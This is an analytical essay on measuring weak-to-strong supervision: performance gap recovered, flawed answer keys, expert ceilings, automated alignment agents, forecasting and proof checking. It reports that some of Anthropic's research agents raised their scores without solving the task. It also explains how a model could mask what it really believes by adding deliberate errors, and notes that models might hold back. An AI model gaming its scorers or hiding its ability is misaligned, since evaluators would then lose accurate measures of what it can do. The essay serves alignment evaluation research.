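Yin and colleagues checked the method on standard benchmarks, using the answer keys to generate the specialists' replies. On MMLU-Pro, 300 complementary labels gave an average estimate of 77.0% for GPT-5-nano, close to the 78.0% from the full key, but the standard deviation across three runs was 12.5 points. Combining full labels with a larger number of complementary ones gave 78.0% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. They also used the estimate to guide an automated search for better AI agents, and the agents it found outperformed hand-designed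 ones. These experiments confirm the arithmetic, but they don't test how reliably real specialists can rule out answers.

Some open problems can be broken down like multiple-choice questions, so the format is less restrictive than it sounds. When a large online service fails, for example, the engineers for each component may be able to say that the fault isn't in theirs. But someone has to know all the possible fields in advance. And if the researcher asked every specialist about every question, the replies would form a complete answer key. The method therefore makes it easier to use what a group of people collectively knows, but it can't supply an answer that no group could work out.

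### Which parts of PGR come back

| Replacement for the answer key | What people must supply | What it produces | Student's gain over the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | Nothing | Accuracy with an unknown bias, or a ranking | Only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models and known |
| AI judge with a correction | A random sample of true labels | Unbiased accuracy | Yes |
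| Critique-resilient benchmarking | Decisions on disputed errors | A ranking, and an upper limit on accuracy | No |
| Peer prediction | Some tasks with known answers, to choose the expert | A ranking | No |
| Complementary labels | Specialists who can rule out answers | Unbiased accuracy | Yes |

Unbiased estimates of the student's and supervisor's accuracy are enough to compute the numerator of PGR, but measuring the ceiling still requires a model trained on correct answers. Without that model, the student's gain over the supervisor gives only a lower limit on PGR, as it would even with a full answer key.

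The specialists' replies could also help train a ceiling model, but that would take far more replies than scoring does. With four options, about a quarter of the replies are "yes", and each "yes" gives a full label that could be used for training.

A ranking doesn't give either of the distances needed to calculate PGR. The supervisor, student and ceiling model rank in the same order with accuracies of 60%, 61% and 90% as with 60%, 89% and 90%, but PGR is 0.03 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. Bradley–Terry scores do contain distances, so one could calculate a fraction from them if a ceiling model existed, but it would differ from PGR in accuracy because the distances are in log-odds. For example, if the three models succeed 60%, 75% and 90% of the time on equally difficult questions, PGR is 0.5 in accuracy and 0.39 in log-odds.

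If the ranking is correct and places a ceiling model above the supervisor, it at least shows whether PGR is negative, between 0 and 1, or greater than 1.

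## Cases where models reached or passed the reference

When a student reaches the ceiling, either the method worked very well or the ceiling was too low. Both explanations are possible for Anthropic's AI agents, which achieved a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 on a laboratory task. The same question arises in exams, medical advice and forecasting, where human experts used to be the reference.

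### How the agents reached 0.97

Wen and colleagues used two small open models to predict which of two replies people prefer, a task that matters for training chatbots. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The gap between the two was wide, the supervisor did better than guessing, and each training run took less than two hours. The test set included replies from two collections that neither model had trained on.

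Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

- ordinary training on weak labels
- training on only the labels the supervisor was confident about
- unsupervised elicitation
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor.

The human researchers' best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, or about 800 agent-hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion and could read the others' findings and code. The correct answers stayed on a separate server, which returned a PGR whenever an agent submitted predictions. Without the starting suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, although Anthropic notes that they still reached almost three times the human PGR.

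The people tuned published methods while the agents were free to invent new ones, so their results are not directly comparable. The agents could also ask for a score as often as they wanted, which in effect made the test set part of the search and tends to inflate the best score. Some agents raised their score without solving the task, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

The ceiling should also be checked. One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.93, trains sixteen copies of the student, shows each copy every pair of replies in both orders, and averages the results. Averaging tends to help a model regardless of the labels it was trained on, so 0.93 is a fair measure of weak supervision only if the ceiling model gets the same treatment. When Burns and colleagues gave their reward models extra training, they gave it to the ceiling model too.

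### Mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues then took two of the methods the agents had found on the chat data and applied them to two new tasks, judging whether mathematics solutions were correct and judging whether computer programs were correct. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code. It relies heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much poorer on code.

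So the best method did transfer, but anyone who had expected 0.97 on code would have been wrong by half the gap.

The last trial used Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, with Anthropic's training system and data on which replies people find helpful. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues give no PGR for this trial, and calculating one would require a weak score and a ceiling.

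The method corrects the supervisor's labels before the student trains on them. It starts from the strong model's own preference and adjusts it according to how reliable the weak label seems. Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better than reply B, and a supervisor that is right 70% of the time picks B. By Bayes' rule, A still has a 63% chance of being better, so the method changes the label to A. If the strong model had given A only a 52% chance, the result would be 32%, and the method would keep the supervisor's label.

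On the production data, the model's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to bring out preferences the model did have, because they only read its choice between the letters A and B without letting it reason first. They also offer a more general explanation, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they were developed on.

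Wen and colleagues tried only one method on Sonnet 4, in one simple form. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* therefore reads too much into the trial when it says the agents' results "vanished in production". Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical account it had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. It is unknown whether the method that reached 0.97 would have done better on Sonnet 4.

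The case shows that a search with constant access to an answer key can find ways of using weak labels that two capable researchers did not find in a week, but it is much weaker evidence about what weak supervision can do without a key. Anthropic hopes that a sufficiently general method could eventually train agents to judge research that no program can score. That plan depends on transfer from tasks with answers to tasks without them, and transfer to a larger model hasn't yet worked even on a task with answers.

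Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas to designing evaluations. If so, the quality of the answer key and the ceiling matters more than it used to, because agents will optimise whatever score they are given.

### Why the follow-up chose failures with benchmarks

The August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, set agents to work on ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks already measure them, unlike the problem of overseeing models on tasks that people can't judge. They also considered the choice safer, since people who have to assess an automated researcher's work themselves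 can miss its mistakes. Finally, human time was the limiting factor in fixing these faults, because each fix takes a slow cycle of proposing, training and testing.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner first wrote that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, "decides whether a fix works". In a later version, with the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they wrote that evaluations specified in advance decide this. The new wording is more accurate because people selected and inspected the benchmarks, and AI judges grade some of the answers.

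Chen and colleagues measure success with a relative of PGR:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The gap is the difference between a perfect score and the model's baseline score before any training by the agents, so measuring it doesn't require a ceiling model. Chen and colleagues report that the agents closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which here means exploiting a loophole in a stated goal. The 26% could mean that the agents missed most of what was possible, or that a model with two billion parameters can't do much better.

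The figures are also geometric means over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps gets 32%, compared with 55% under an ordinary average. A method gets zero if it fails to improve on even one benchmark. This discourages agents from neglecting a benchmark, but it means the result is not the share closed of any particular gap.

Several checks suggest that the improvements were real. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In most cases they also helped in open-ended audits, where another AI model invents new situations to provoke the fault. But all ten methods lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and the closed fraction does not reflect these drops. The rule meant to exclude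 methods that harm a model's abilities did not exclude them, because it could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% in the audits, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The released model is a useful reference, but its score reflects only one company's training, so a method could score higher without reaching the true ceiling.

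Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some faults have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. The agents then have nothing to optimise, but they can still do useful work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of similar experiments at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes a run in which the agents reached the top of the scale almost immediately. Since they could not raise the score any further, they could pursue only what the researchers had actually wanted, and they devised harder tests of their own. The organisation considered this by far the most successful of the three runs it described.

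### Errors in the hardest exams

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in many subjects, which its organisers intended as a test at the limit of human knowledge. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did not require reviewers to check a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, even though the expert's answer is the obvious answer key for such questions.

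The way they selected questions probably made errors in the answer key more common. They rejected questions that leading models could answer, and even a perfect model is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key and models can solve 80% of the others. Out of 100 submissions, the filter keeps 19 sound questions and all five faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

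Audits found error rates of about that size. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents to search the scientific literature, noticed the problem while testing its own agent. Its reviewers then found that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports. Phan and colleagues did their own recheck and estimated expert disagreement at about 18% for biology, chemistry and health, and at 15.4% overall. The 18% rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to count as disagreement. The error rate of an expert key therefore depends on which experts one asks and how one combines their opinions.

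The largest audit is by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*. They approved 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect anyone's score, so the share of questions with a faulty problem or answer is lower than these numbers suggest. Where the problem or answer did change, the effect was large:

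| Model | Original, all questions | Revised, all questions | Original, corrected questions only | Revised, corrected questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |

On the corrected questions, GPT-5.2 moves from third place to first. If Grok were the supervisor, GPT-5.2 the student and Gemini the ceiling, the corrections would raise PGR on those questions from 0.58 to 1.61. A student that seemed to have closed just over half of the gap would turn out to have passed the ceiling. Over all questions, PGR would rise only from 0.65 to 0.74.

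The revised key may be biased in the opposite direction. Zhai and colleagues had leading models attempt each question several times and used the results as evidence about which answers were wrong. Experts made the final decisions, but a mistake shared by several models could have influenced them. The 689 uncertain questions are perhaps more important for the target setting, because nobody could establish whether the questions and their answers were sound. In physics, engineering and the humanities, most of the questions that failed the first check were uncertain rather than clearly wrong.

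### When the expert ceiling falls below the model

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on conversations about health. A group of 262 physicians from 26 specialties helped develop it and wrote the criteria for grading replies. Physicians also wrote their own replies, and National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports that those written without AI assistance scored below the replies of the most advanced models.

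In another part of the test, the physicians tried to improve models' replies. *Evaluating AI Models for Healthcare with HealthBench* reports that they could improve the replies of older models but no longer consistently those of the newest ones tested, which are now well over a year old. The result is a limited measure of medical skill, because criteria that reward completeness favour long written replies, which doctors seldom have time to produce. But it matters for sandwiching, in which experts are supposed to show what the model could do under good supervision, because physicians can't demonstrate a higher ceiling if they can't improve the model's replies.

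The effect on PGR depends on what the experts supply. If they supply only the ceiling, and the correct answers come from elsewhere, a student that beats them has a PGR above 1, as with any ceiling set too low.

The experts may instead write the answer key, in which case PGR can't exceed 1 and the distortion is harder to see. Suppose that on yes/no questions non-experts are right 70% of the time and experts 90%, and that the experts' errors are unrelated to those of the non-experts and their students. A PGR of 1 then means full agreement with the experts.

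| Student | True accuracy | Agreement with experts | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better than the non-experts | 80% | 74% | 0.24 |
| Better than the experts | 95% | 86% | 0.59 |
| Always right | 100% | 90% | 0.71 |
| Imitates the experts exactly | 90% | 100% | 1.00 |

A student that is always right scores 0.71, while one that copies every expert mistake scores 1. Choosing training methods by this score therefore favors those that teach models to copy expert mistakes. This bias does little harm while models are much worse than the experts, because learning to agree with experts is then mostly learning to be right. It starts to matter at about the point where the model's own answers become useful.

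Physicians wrote both HealthBench's grading criteria and the replies that the models outscored. Models can beat physicians' replies on physicians' criteria because recognising a good reply is easier than writing one. But a reply earns no extra credit for being better in a way the physicians didn't think of.

### When events and proofs supply the answers

Forecasting doesn't have this problem, because each question is eventually resolved, whether or not any expert knew the answer. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. If questions from different seasons are comparable, the bots closed about 99% of the gap in little more than a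 year. The score would be just as meaningful if the bots had moved ahead.

The 99% is a fraction of the distance to the best human forecasters. The distance to the best possible forecast is unknown, because nobody knows how much of the future is unpredictable. If an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the true probability is 95%, the best possible expected error is about 0.05. An average error of 0.21 is therefore as good as possible on questions of the first kind but poor on the second, and outcomes alone rarely show which kind a question was.

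Mathematical results can be checked faster. A proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can establish that a theorem is true even if no mathematician could have found the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proofs, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

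The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems. Nobody knows how many of the 4,000 it could have solved, so this figure doesn't measure how much of its ability OpenAI brought out. If better prompts and more attempts would have produced results on 600 problems, the first attempt achieved 62% of what was possible, but if the number is 3,000, it achieved 12%. Every checked proof raises the lower limit on what the model can do, but a failed attempt doesn't set an upper limit, because the model might have needed a different prompt or even held back.

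### Which alignment properties have a comparable check

In mathematics and forecasting, researchers can check answers without relying on expert judgement, but they still don't know the ceiling on performance. For most of the properties that alignment researchers care about, even the correct answers are only partly available.

| Property | What can settle it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that matches accuracy | Outcomes of many questions | Questions that nobody ever resolves |
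| Ignoring instructions hidden in a document | A program that detects whether the model carried them out | Kinds of attack that nobody has tried |
| Not lying under pressure | The model's answer to the same question without pressure | A model that tells the same lie both times |
| Doing what the user intended | The user's verdict, or a formal specification | Effects the user overlooks and wishes the specification omits |

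A model's stated confidence is the closest case to forecasting, because it can eventually be checked against events. If a model says it is 80% sure of each of 1,000 answers, about 800 should prove right. Chen and colleagues included "concealing uncertainty" among their ten faults.

Honesty is harder to measure because it depends on whether a model says what it believes, and outcomes only show what is true. Suppose a model privately expects an event with 90% confidence but reports 60%. One such report would look slightly cautious if the event happened, and many would look underconfident. But the model could hide this by adding enough errors that its 60% forecasts came true 60% of the time. It would then look like an honest model that knew less. Telling the two apart requires knowing how well the model could have forecast, which is the unknown ceiling.

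In software, a proof that a program meets its specification partly checks whether the program does what the user intended. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a checker will correctly accept the proof. Someone has to notice that the specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Most programmers would spot this omission in a short program, but for a million lines of code that no person can follow, perhaps nobody could list everything the user wanted.
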